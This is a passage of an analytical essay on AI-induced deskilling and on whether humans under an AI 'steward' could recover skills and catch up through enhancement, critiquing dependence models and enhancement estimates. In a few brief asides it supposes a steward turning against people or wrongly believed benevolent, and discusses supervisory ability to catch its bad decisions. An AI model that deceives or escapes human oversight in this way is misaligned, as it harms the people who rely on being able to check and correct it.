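The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet this cutoff by copying answers. They therefore dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they selected people with a pretest that everyone took unaided. The gap in problems solved was 6 points instead of 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, which also used a pretest, both differences were significant.

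In each experiment, the difference in skipping is about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Giving up could therefore explain up to half of the lower scores. The rest comes from problems that people attempted and got wrong, though some of those errors may also reflect less effort.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. People who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. The pattern fits the Turkish experiment, in which the harm, if real, came with the chatbot that gave answers.

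Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. People who have just seen a machine finish a task in seconds may come to feel that doing it themselves takes unreasonably long. They also don't get the experience of struggling with a problem and solving it, which would have taught them what they can do. Both effects could grow over time, since someone who finds unaided work more tiresome will delegate more. But participants may simply have been annoyed to lose a helpful tool halfway through a low-paid task. In the last two experiments, the researchers also removed a sidebar from the control group, but it had contained only old solutions or general tips, so few people would have missed it. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping a fraction problem, so the experiments do not show that people would give up on something they cared about, which might or might not include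 parity.

### The inference gap

The foreclosure argument concerns several generations and people's general ability to think, understand and decide. The experiments last from 15 minutes to a few years and test particular skills, such as adding fractions or spotting polyps. The longest, by Okumura and colleagues, followed colonoscopies for three years after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues report that it found detection without AI held steady.

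The effect of a lifetime of AI use can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term effects. If every session with an AI lowered people's scores by another six points, as in the second fractions experiment, they would be unable to solve any of the problems after thirteen sessions. The effect must level off somewhere, and it may fade within an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they do not know whether the effect lasts or builds up. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant link between the length of an intervention and its effect on learning. This is weak evidence against steady accumulation, and little can be inferred from it about a lifetime of use.

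Differences between groups can also change after an experiment ends. Corbett and Tangen (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could correct people's misconceptions about psychology. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the corrective conversation's advantage over a neutral one shrank from 37 to 21 points on a 100-point scale after two months. Over half of that change seems to have come from improvement in the comparison group. The study concerned beliefs, but differences in skill could also change over time. Pupils who learn less from one lesson may catch up in the next, or fall further behind because the next lesson builds on it.

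Short experiments could overstate the danger because they take the tool away before people have had time to adjust. They also test the skill that the AI had taken over, so they miss whatever people learned to do with the time it saved. None of these experiments measured general ability, and a person who no longer practises arithmetic may reason as well as ever about other things.

The studies could also understate the loss. The Polish doctors had practised for decades before they used the AI, and the participants in the other studies had learned to read and count largely without it. Children who grew up under a steward might never learn such basic skills. Liu and colleagues point out that people need skills like fractions to learn algebra, even if a calculator can handle the fractions, so a small early loss could block much later learning. To test this, researchers would have to assign children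 to different kinds of AI help for years and then examine their reasoning without it long after the help had ended, and parents and schools might well refuse.

AI researchers have so far paid little attention to deskilling. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject, although the conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, education and psychology, where researchers usually ask whether a particular tool is safe to introduce.

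All these studies also relied on people who still had the skill, such as teachers who could solve the exam problems and pathologists who could tell an adenoma from a harmless growth. If a whole society failed to acquire an ability, researchers would have no unaffected group to compare it with, and people might depend on the steward to tell them what they could no longer do.

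## Can abilities be regained after long dependence?

Lost skills close off parity only if people cannot learn them again. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a society that hands more and more of its thinking to AI, and concludes that past a certain point the society cannot recover its abilities even if it gives up the AI.

### The enrichment paradox

The model tracks two quantities that range from 0 to 1. Capability, H, is the share of full competence that people have when they work unaided. Delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand to AI. Each has an equation for its rate of change:

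dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The other symbols are:

- K: the AI's capability, on a scale where 1 is a fully competent human.
- α and β: the speeds at which people learn through practice and forget through disuse.
- ε: a small constant, usually 0.01, that lets people start learning even when H is zero. It represents what education and training can still supply.
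- γ: how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's capability and their own.
- δ and D̄: the strength of social pressure, and the average delegation in the population. If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D.

The first equation multiplies the factors that determine learning, so learning stops if any of them is zero. People learn faster if they already know something, more slowly as they approach mastery, and only from tasks they do themselves. They forget fastest when they are skilled and delegate everything. According to the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, and social pressure further increases delegation.

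If K is below 1, the society settles into either full capability with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) or no capability with full delegation (H = 0, D = 1), depending on where it starts. The first state stops being stable when K reaches 1, and above 1 the society can settle only into full dependence. A steward would outperform every unenhanced human, so K would be above 1.

The paper's best-known number, a threshold near K = 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 people whose skills and habits vary at random. Average capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold where the fall is steepest. The threshold is below 1 because random fluctuations push some people into dependence early. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise populations of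 predators and prey.

### What the data support

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from four earlier studies, using one observed loss and one length of time from each:

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

The Polish doctors' 21% relative drop in adenoma detection over 12 weeks, for example, gives a β of 0.02 a week. A formula with one unknown will fit a single observation perfectly even if the model is wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have zero degrees of freedom.

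Some of the losses were not forgetting. The Turkish pupils who scored 17% lower after using the open chatbot had learned less, but nobody had shown that they forgot anything. The 38% figure for airline pilots is the share who failed a test of situational awareness, not the average loss of skill. The four rates are also in different units (per session, per week and per month), so it means little that they span "a factor of ~25".

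A larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues used internet adoption in each country as a stand-in for D and fitted three parameters. The fitted model accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but it also needs a starting level for each country, which they do not count among the three. More importantly, they supplied D from outside the model, so the test does not check the second equation, and the model has two stable states only when the equations work together.

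In their discussion, they write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. Irreversibility is also untested, since testing it would require a long study of whether people recover after they lose access to AI. They cite the Turkish pupils who used the hint-giving tutor as preliminary support, saying they "recovered fully". But these pupils had shown no loss to recover from, and they took each exam minutes after practising.

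### How long recovery would take

The published equations themselves give reason to doubt that the loss would be irreversible. Suppose people have lost all capability and then stop delegating, so that H = 0 and D = 0. The forgetting term vanishes and the learning term stays positive until H reaches 1. Solving the first equation gives the time needed to reach a capability of H:

time = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

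This solution is an analysis of the equations and does not appear in the paper. For H = 0.9, it gives the following times:

| ε | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 | 61 | 236 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 84 | 322 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 135 | 519 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 182 | 700 |

The simulations use α = 0.05, while the value fitted to the PISA scores is 0.013. Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so dividing the starting level ε by ten lengthens recovery by less than half when ε is already small. Recovery is slow at first but speeds up, because each bit of knowledge makes the next easier to learn.

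Park and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of recovery time. In their supplement, reaching H = 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, but the formula gives 92. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which is how long full recovery would take if learning never sped up. Elsewhere they report that the time rises from 28 to 78 units as ε falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The formula reproduces that range for people who start at H = 0.01 and aim for 0.5.

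The fitted α describes how slowly national averages shift, so it is a poor guide to how fast a generation could learn mathematics with good teachers. Its unit is not stated, but if time is counted in years, as the dates of the PISA scores suggest, the 519-unit wait would be 519 years. The model puts the average 15-year-old of 2003 at H = 0.64. At the fitted rate, reaching that level from zero would take almost 400 years, whereas real pupils do it in 15.

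With β at 0.004 a year, ten years of total delegation would lower H from 0.64 to 0.61, and people could regain that loss in about eight years without AI. The fitted rates therefore don't support the claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

### Why people would stay dependent

What persists in the model is delegation. Recovery begins only once people do more for themselves, and the second equation lets D fall only if

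H > K + (δ/γ)D

With the simulations' usual values, δ and γ are equal, so H would have to exceed K + D. In a society that delegates nearly everything, D is close to 1 and nobody can be skilled enough to meet this condition. People could relearn everything if they stopped delegating, but nothing in the model makes them stop. They respond only to how good the AI is now and what others do, so nobody accepts lower quality today to be more capable in 20 years.

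*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) traces the trap to the same cause, using a separate model in which practice also builds skill and disuse erodes it. If people delegate a fixed share of their tasks, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started, and with no delegation that level is full skill. Two outcomes are possible only when people adjust how much they delegate to how well the AI performs. The more capable the AI, the more starting points lead to low skill and heavy delegation. Like Park's model, this one shows what could happen under certain assumptions, and Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate it to real people.

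Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who count the loss of practice as a drawback of delegating. The equations imply that if this drawback is large enough, people will start doing things themselves however little skill they have left. It must outweigh the full difference in quality between the AI's work and an unskilled person's. Few people would or should accept such a drop in quality in surgery or bridge design. It is much easier to accept in a classroom, where a wrong answer harms nobody, but people would still need enough motivation to go to class.

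People might instead spend the time they save improving at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. If the AI could perform only one skill, people who put their saved time into the other ended up slightly more capable overall. Once the AI could perform both, both skills collapsed. A steward would leave few skills that it couldn't perform, so people would have to practise things it already does better.

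### Practice quotas

A society could require such practice before its skills disappear. Park and colleagues simulated rules that reserve a fixed share of tasks for people working without AI, with K set to 0.9 and everyone starting with a capability of about 0.8.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Capability after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| No quota | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
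| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20% quota, or one AI-free day in a five-day week, leaves people with a capability of 0.305, which is 92% more than with no quota. But that is less than half of what they started with, and it is below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as the minimum for resilience. Only the 40% quota reaches that level. Unplanned failures also preserve some capability. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability settled at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. A steward that never fails would remove this accidental practice, though it could schedule outages.

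Quotas would probably have to be larger under a steward, which could take over every task outside the quota. The simulated AI covers only 70% of tasks, a setting that appears in neither equation. At the simulations' rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, the first equation gives a final capability below 0.01 with D fixed at 0.8 (a 20% quota), about 0.15 with a 40% quota, and about 0.61 with a 60% quota. People keep much of their skill only if they do more than β/(α + β) of tasks themselves, which is 37.5% at these rates and about 24% at the rates fitted to PISA.

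No one has measured these rates for general thinking, so the percentages are not a basis for policy. The model also assumes that people practise by doing ordinary work. An hour of training should teach more than an hour of routine work, and students can practise on simulated patients while the steward treats the real ones. That would remove most of the drawbacks of a quota, though it would still take people's time.

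Anyone running such a programme would need to test more than routine performance. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a model in which people who rely on AI still perform acceptably at familiar tasks but become less able to cope when conditions change. If the model is right, a society could meet its quota by repeating the same exercises every year and still lose the ability to judge a new kind of problem, such as whether an enhancement is safe.

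### Recoveries that have happened

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, waiting until he had forgotten them, and timing how long he took to memorise them again. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept this finding and argue that the irreversibility in Park's model depends on crossing a threshold and is not absolute. They still worry that people who depend on AI may need a skill before they have time to relearn it, as when a pilot's autopilot fails.

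Enhancement need not be that kind of emergency. If people decided 150 years into a delay that they wanted parity, they could spend decades preparing while the steward kept everything running. They would have much less time if the steward broke down or turned against them, but parity would not be their most urgent problem then.

Faster relearning helps only people who once learned the skill. For the grandchildren of those who stopped practising, a better comparison is a population that learns something from scratch. When Japanese colonial rule of Korea ended in 1945, roughly three quarters of adults in the south could not read. Within a few decades most could, thanks to mass schooling, adult literacy campaigns and an alphabet that is easy to learn. People could learn without literate parents, but they needed a literate minority to teach them.

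People can relearn a lost skill from teachers in a distant community. By the 1970s, hardly anyone in Hawaii could still navigate the open ocean without instruments, as their ancestors had. In 1976, Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe Hōkūleʻa from Hawaii to Tahiti by the stars and the swell. Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian, studied with Piailug and learned the stars in a planetarium, then navigated the same route himself in 1980. The revival depended on a few islanders who had never stopped practising. If an AI steward serves the whole world, there may be no such group left unless people deliberately maintain one.

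Without practitioners, recovery can be slow even when records survive. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads, in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000, it decided to resume production. Most of the original staff were no longer available, and their successors had to reconstruct the process from historical records, according to a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article cited in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. They did not succeed until 2008. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

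The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted that retirements had made the work harder but said that the new material was at least as good as the old. GAO also blamed poor management. The NNSA had known that Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks, yet it opened the new plant about a year late and did not use its pilot plant to test the process as planned. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the work had simply needed more emphasis. Nuclear Watch is an advocacy group that favours disarmament, and it had reason to play down the difficulty because others had used the problem to argue for new warheads.

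Fogbank was a single material, and the state trying to make it again was wealthy and had thousands of weapons scientists. A society trying to recover whole fields of knowledge would have far more to do and might have nobody trained in neighbouring fields. But a determined society could manage an effort that took eight years and $69 million, so the case supports the weaker conclusion that waiting makes parity harder to achieve, not impossible.

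### The steward as teacher and archive

A steward could supply much of what the Fogbank team lacked by recording how experts work while there still are experts, keeping those records for centuries and teaching anyone who asked. Good records help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its scientists still use production records from the Rocky Flats plant, which closed decades ago, because the staff there documented every process in detail.

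Records contain only what somebody noticed or measured. The Los Alamos article traced part of the trouble with Fogbank to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The first makers had unknowingly depended on this impurity, which modern purification removed. A steward with laboratories could presumably rediscover such things by experiment, but people would still have to learn them.

In Park's model, a better archive raises ε, the amount that survives, and a better teacher raises α, the rate at which people learn. Raising ε tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, shortens recovery by 38%. A fairly modest improvement in teaching, enough to make people learn 1.6 times as fast, shortens it by the same amount. The experiments in which AI-written help taught people mathematics suggest that such teaching is possible, though nobody has tried to rebuild a whole field that way.

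Teaching could also limit the loss while people still depend on the steward. Huang and Vishnoi add a version of their model in which people learn by studying the AI's work. If everyone delegates everything, skill then no longer falls to zero but settles at

λθₐ / (λ + Δ)

where θₐ is the AI's skill, λ is how fast people learn from its work (Huang and Vishnoi call this β) and Δ is how fast they forget. If people learned as quickly as they forgot, they would keep half the AI's level of skill without doing any of the work themselves. This assumes that people can follow what the AI has done and bother to study it, which is doubtful for plans far beyond human understanding.

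Supervisory parity, the ability to catch a steward's bad decisions, would be harder to regain if the steward did all the teaching. The medical students who practised with a faulty AI learned its mistakes along with its correct diagnoses, and people taught only by the steward could do the same on a larger scale. This matters less where mistakes are easy to detect. A badly taught navigator finds out by failing to reach Tahiti, and a mathematician can check a proof step by step. But nobody can quickly check a judgement about how a constitution will work over the next century. For such questions, people would need teachers and textbooks independent of the steward, kept in use from the start.

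### Does enhancement require the old skills?

People may not need to recover ordinary skills before reaching individual parity, since they can receive an enhancement without understanding it. Enhancement could also speed up relearning. A child with improved genes would still need schooling but might learn faster. A person running as a whole brain emulation at 100 times normal speed could complete 12 years of schooling in about six weeks, if the computer could sustain that speed.

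So it may make sense to enhance first and study afterwards. In Park's equations, such enhancement would raise α, and tripling α cuts the recovery time to a third. Enhancement might also raise the ceiling on human capability, which the model fixes at 1. If the ceiling rose above the steward's level, people would have a reason to delegate less even under the second equation, because they would eventually do the work better themselves.

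To decide whether to accept the enhancement, people would need some of the abilities they were trying to regain. They could judge it partly by watching what happens to volunteers, as patients judge a medicine they don't understand by its results. Changes in memory or reaction time would be easy to measure. It would be harder to tell whether a volunteer whose values have changed has become wiser or has been damaged, and the volunteer's own opinion would not settle the question.

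Only some people need to be able to make that judgement. A society might maintain a few thousand neuroscientists, doctors and philosophers who regularly work without the steward and train their own successors, as the navigators of Satawal did. That would require far less practice than keeping everyone's skills at their present level. Everyone else would have to trust these experts, but people already rely on experts to judge whether drugs are safe.

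## Would a late start leave humans too far behind to catch up?

A society that kept its neuroscientists in training for 150 years could still end up further from parity than when it started, because parity means matching the best AI systems, which may have improved throughout the delay. Relearning old skills would only restore the abilities people once had. Whether people could catch up depends on how fast AI improves, how fast enhancement could raise human ability once it began, and whether AI ever stops improving.

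### The arithmetic of a moving target

Suppose that one number measures how capable a mind is, and that AI capability grows by a constant proportion every year. It is then easiest to work with natural logarithms, because steady proportional growth adds the same amount to the logarithm each year. Call the AI's growth rate a, and let h be the rate at which human capability grows once enhancement begins. If humans start level with the AI and then stand still for a delay of T years, the logarithmic gap at the end is

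gap = aT

From then on, the gap shrinks by h − a each year, so

time to catch up = aT / (h − a)

Humans catch up only if h exceeds a. With a = 0.10, h = 0.15 and T = 50, the gap is 5, so the AI is about 150 times as capable as a person. The gap then shrinks by 0.05 a year, so humans need 100 years to close it and reach parity in year 150. Each year of waiting therefore postpones parity by three years, one of waiting and two of catching up. The catch-up time is very sensitive to h. It would be 50 years at h = 0.20 and 500 years at h = 0.11.

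A real steward would already be more capable than people when the delay began. If it were ten times as capable, that would add 2.3 to the gap and 46 years to the time needed to catch up, but the delay would not be the cause of those extra years. People would reach supervisory parity sooner than full parity. If they could reliably check the work of a system three times as capable as themselves, they would have to close only 3.9 of the original gap of 5, which would take 78 years instead of 100.

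The result changes if AI reaches a ceiling. If it stops improving after 30 years, for example, the gap stops growing at 3, and humans who start after that close it in 3/0.15 = 20 years, however late they start.

| Delay | Gap at the end of the delay, no ceiling | Parity, no ceiling | Parity if AI stops improving in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | year 30 | year 30 |
| 30 years | 3 | year 90 | year 50 |
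| 50 years | 5 | year 150 | year 70 |
| 200 years | 20 | year 600 | year 220 |

If AI reaches a ceiling, each year of waiting delays parity by one year instead of three. Humans can also catch up while improving more slowly than AI once did. At h = 0.05, a third of the rate in the example, they would still close the gap of 3 in 60 years. But they can catch up only if they can reach the same ceiling.

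These figures are meaningful only if a single scale can measure both kinds of mind. Pocket calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for half a century but can do almost nothing else. An AI might be a thousand times better than a person at writing software and only slightly better at judging character, in which case there is no single gap to close. The scale also treats faster thinking as equivalent to better thinking, although a hundred mediocre chess players are not equivalent to a grandmaster. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant, since enhancement would probably come in jumps and AI might help to develop it.

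### Embryo selection

For genetic methods, the length of a human childhood limits h. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), written before companies sold intelligence predictions for embryos, Shulman and Bostrom judged that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought large effects could build up over several generations.

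Parents can now buy the service. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a company calculates a polygenic score for each one by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. As a fertility doctor told CBS News in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, this is screening and does not change any genes. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking at random, is roughly

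gain in IQ points = 15 × m × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and m is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves it because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the whole population.

To estimate how well a polygenic score can help a couple choose among their embryos, its R² (the share of variation in a trait that the score predicts) has to come from comparisons between siblings. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, about half of what these scores predict about cognitive and educational outcomes reflects differences between families, which don't help in choosing among one couple's embryos.

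Most of the disagreement about how well selection works is disagreement about R². *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the scores of the time. In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics claimed about 5 points for the best of five embryos and 7 for the best of ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). A critic of the industry, in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculated that even the best possible score of this type would add only 6 points with ten embryos. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, had earlier put the upper limit at 9. The formula reproduces all these estimates, and it also shows how little a larger number of embryos would help:

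| Estimate | R² | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 scores | about 4% (inferred) | 3 | 5 |
| The Infinitesimal, upper limit | 14% | 6 | 10 |
| Nucleus, own claim | 19% | 7 | 12 |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 | 15 |

The Nucleus figure is the company's own, and it includes an upward adjustment for the unreliability of the short reasoning test behind it. For comparison, The Infinitesimal notes that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. A week before Nucleus announced its figure, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The professional body for American fertility doctors had already concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

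Even if the company is right, embryo selection is slow. Nobody knows how to convert IQ points into capability, but suppose, generously, that 15 points double what a person can do. If every couple in every generation chose the best of ten embryos, with 30 years between generations, h would be about 0.011. Humans would keep pace only with an AI that took more than 60 years to double its capability, and AI systems have improved far faster than that since the 2010s. If 15 points multiplied a person's capability by ten, h would still be only 0.036.

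Very few couples select embryos. City News Service's *Super babies?* cites a *Washington Post* investigation that put the number of screened children worldwide in the hundreds in 2025, with the oldest just over five. Researchers therefore cannot compare predictions with these children's adult abilities until the late 2030s.

A proposed technique called iterated embryo selection would avoid the wait for each generation to grow up. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos, select again and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations within a fraction of one human childhood. If each round added 7 points, ten rounds would add 70, but the real gain would probably be smaller. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and a genetic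 score based on ordinary people may not predict much about embryos far outside the ordinary range.

Childhood would still cause a delay, but only once. While the first children spent 20 years growing up, an AI improving at a = 0.10 would become about seven times as capable. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs, but City News Service describes such work as at the frontier of biotechnology. Editing many genes at once could also produce larger gains than selection. Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight expects such editing to be "quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

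### Brain-computer interfaces

Embryo selection can't help people already born. Brain-computer interfaces might, but surgeons have so far implanted them mainly to restore lost abilities. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman whose illness had left her unable to speak intelligibly could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so the device, though a great help to her, would slow down anyone who can talk.

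Yudkowsky and Soares want humans to become smarter, but they doubt that brain implants would do much for healthy people. They point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that a screen already sends information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system absorbs written words quite well. To teach someone faster than reading does, an implant would have to connect new knowledge in the right way to the thoughts, beliefs and skills she already has, and neuroscientists do not know how the brain stores any of these. Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to improve on for sending instructions out of the brain.

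They add that if scientists began to decode how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could finish the work. In the arithmetic above, research meant to raise h would then also raise a, perhaps by more.

This argument is convincing about bandwidth, the speed at which information moves in and out of the brain. It applies less to a device that changed how the brain works, for example by letting a person hold fifty ideas in mind at once, because that would not need a faster connection to anything outside. But such a device would be far more ambitious than one that moves a cursor or decodes speech.

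### Whole brain emulation

An emulated person would not have to grow up again and could think faster than neurons allow. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to transfer a person to a computer. In the method that many people expect to become feasible first, technicians would freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model, destroying the brain in the process. In a gradual version, tiny devices would attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one at a time. A harmless scan detailed enough to copy a living brain would be preferable, but Chalmers did not foresee such technology soon.

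Biologists have made progress on the recording step. They published the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. If the size of the largest complete diagram kept growing at the average rate between the worm and the fly, about 0.16 a year on the logarithmic scale, a human diagram would be complete a little after 2100. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and better automation could make the date much earlier. An emulation would also require more than a wiring diagram. Decades after mapping the worm, biologists still could not reliably predict its behaviour from the map, partly because it does not show how strongly each neuron affects the others.

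Once emulation worked, h could jump. Running a person at 100 times normal speed would add 4.6 to the logarithm of her capability if capability rises in proportion to speed, nearly closing the gap left by the 50-year delay in the example. But if the AI's advantage is better ideas, she might only produce ordinary ideas 100 times as fast. Closing that gap would require changing the emulated mind itself, though programmers could test changes on copies without waiting 20 years for each result.

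An emulation that caught up with the AI might also not be the person who was copied. On biological theories of consciousness, no computer model is conscious, so the person would not survive in it. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. He argues that if devices replaced a person's neurons one by one while behaviour stayed the same, consciousness would most plausibly remain, because it seems implausible that it would vanish with a single neuron or fade while the person sincerely reported no change. He is less sure that the upload would be the same person. In his example, a harmless scan of Dave leaves two beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to think that BioDave is the original. DigiDave may then reach parity with the AI without bringing BioDave any closer to it.

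### Could humans have kept pace without a delay?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans would lose the race with AI whenever they started. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the car arrived, even with a 20-year head start. Engineers designing a car can use whatever works, while someone improving a horse has to keep it alive and work around its anatomy. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that a person might someday download experiences and control ten computers with her mind, but says that by then an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

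If this is right, the capability gap is a much weaker argument against delay. People who enhanced themselves at once would fall behind too, so those who waited would not lose a parity they could otherwise have had. But the comparison is about "unrestrained" AI progress. It gives a good reason to think that h will stay below a while AI is improving quickly, but little evidence about whether humans could catch up after AI had slowed down or stopped.

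De Garis objects that even if people merged with machines, the human part of the merged mind would soon be irrelevant. Goertzel reports that de Garis distinguishes Terrans, who put humanity's survival above everything else, from Cosmists, who would welcome superior successors, and Cyborgists, who hope to avoid the choice by merging. De Garis considers the Cyborgist hope largely an illusion. The arithmetic supports him if the human part cannot grow. Suppose a person and a machine contribute equally to a merged mind, and the machine part then grows at 10% a year. After 50 years, the human part supplies less than 1% of the total.

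The human part could still have substantial influence with a small share of the computing power, because it could set the goals that the machine part pursues. But it would then rely on the far more capable machine part to pursue those goals faithfully, much as people living under a steward would. De Garis's objection is also weaker against emulation, because an emulated mind can grow along with the hardware.

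### Why enhance humans first?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance humans before anyone builds superintelligence so that people become clever enough to solve the alignment problem (how to give AI systems safe goals). Unlike matching AI, solving that problem does not get harder every year, so the time required is the gap divided by h and does not depend on a. For example, if the solution required people four times as capable as today's best researchers, reaching that level would take about 28 years at an h of 0.05.

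*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a correct solution from one that merely seems correct, much as alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. They would only need to know how to build a safe superintelligence, not match one themselves.

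The plan works only if nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They do not think enhanced researchers could win a six-year race, and expect them to need years or decades, in addition to the time the children would need to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 would be about 13 when the AI Futures Project's proposed pause ends in 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the plan's success is very uncertain and recommend pursuing other approaches alongside it. They also accept that a team of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might seize power, and would reduce this risk by raising intelligence slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people and carefully designing the institution around them.

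The case for enhancing humans first only partly applies to a society that already has a benevolent steward, because someone there has either solved the alignment problem or been very lucky. People there still need to know which. If they cannot tell a sound solution from one that is merely convincing, they may believe that their steward is benevolent when it is not, and enhancing them after it has taken power may be too late to help. Even someone who sees no hurry about individual parity therefore has a reason to seek supervisory parity before the delay begins.

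### When AI stops improving

Chalmers was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about humans becoming the equals of AI systems. The integration he preferred could begin after AI had pulled ahead, so it requires only that AI's lead not be permanent.

The argument from technological maturity gives a reason to expect AI progress to slow. At technological maturity, nearly all physically possible capabilities have been developed, so little progress remains. Physical laws limit how fast a signal can travel and how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. As AI approaches these limits, its rate of improvement falls toward zero. A mind that began as a human and now runs on the same kind of hardware faces the same limits, so it can go on improving after the AI has almost stopped. The gap then closes eventually, whether people start in year 10 or year 1,000.

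However, the ceiling could be very high. De Garis's grain of sand, which could potentially do more computation than the whole human race, suggests that it is. If AI could still become 10³⁰ times as capable, the remaining logarithmic distance would be 69. AI would take 690 years to cover it at a = 0.10, and humans starting afterwards at h = 0.15 would need another 460. Parity would still be possible, but the ceiling would make little practical difference to people living through those centuries.

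Many tasks have much lower ceilings. No AI can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, and once two doctors always reach the correct diagnosis, it no longer matters which is more intelligent. People might therefore reach parity field by field, long before they reach it in general. They would reach it last in fields where more intelligence always helps, such as strategy against intelligent opponents.

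The argument also assumes that a human improved to the physical limit would still count as the same human. A mind that has replaced its memory and ways of reasoning with the best possible versions, and runs at the highest possible speed, may have little in common with the original except its history. Someone who thinks being the same human requires more than a shared history might conclude that humans have a lower limit than AI, which would make some gap permanent. Even if the physical limit were the same for both, that would not give people an equal share of the computers.

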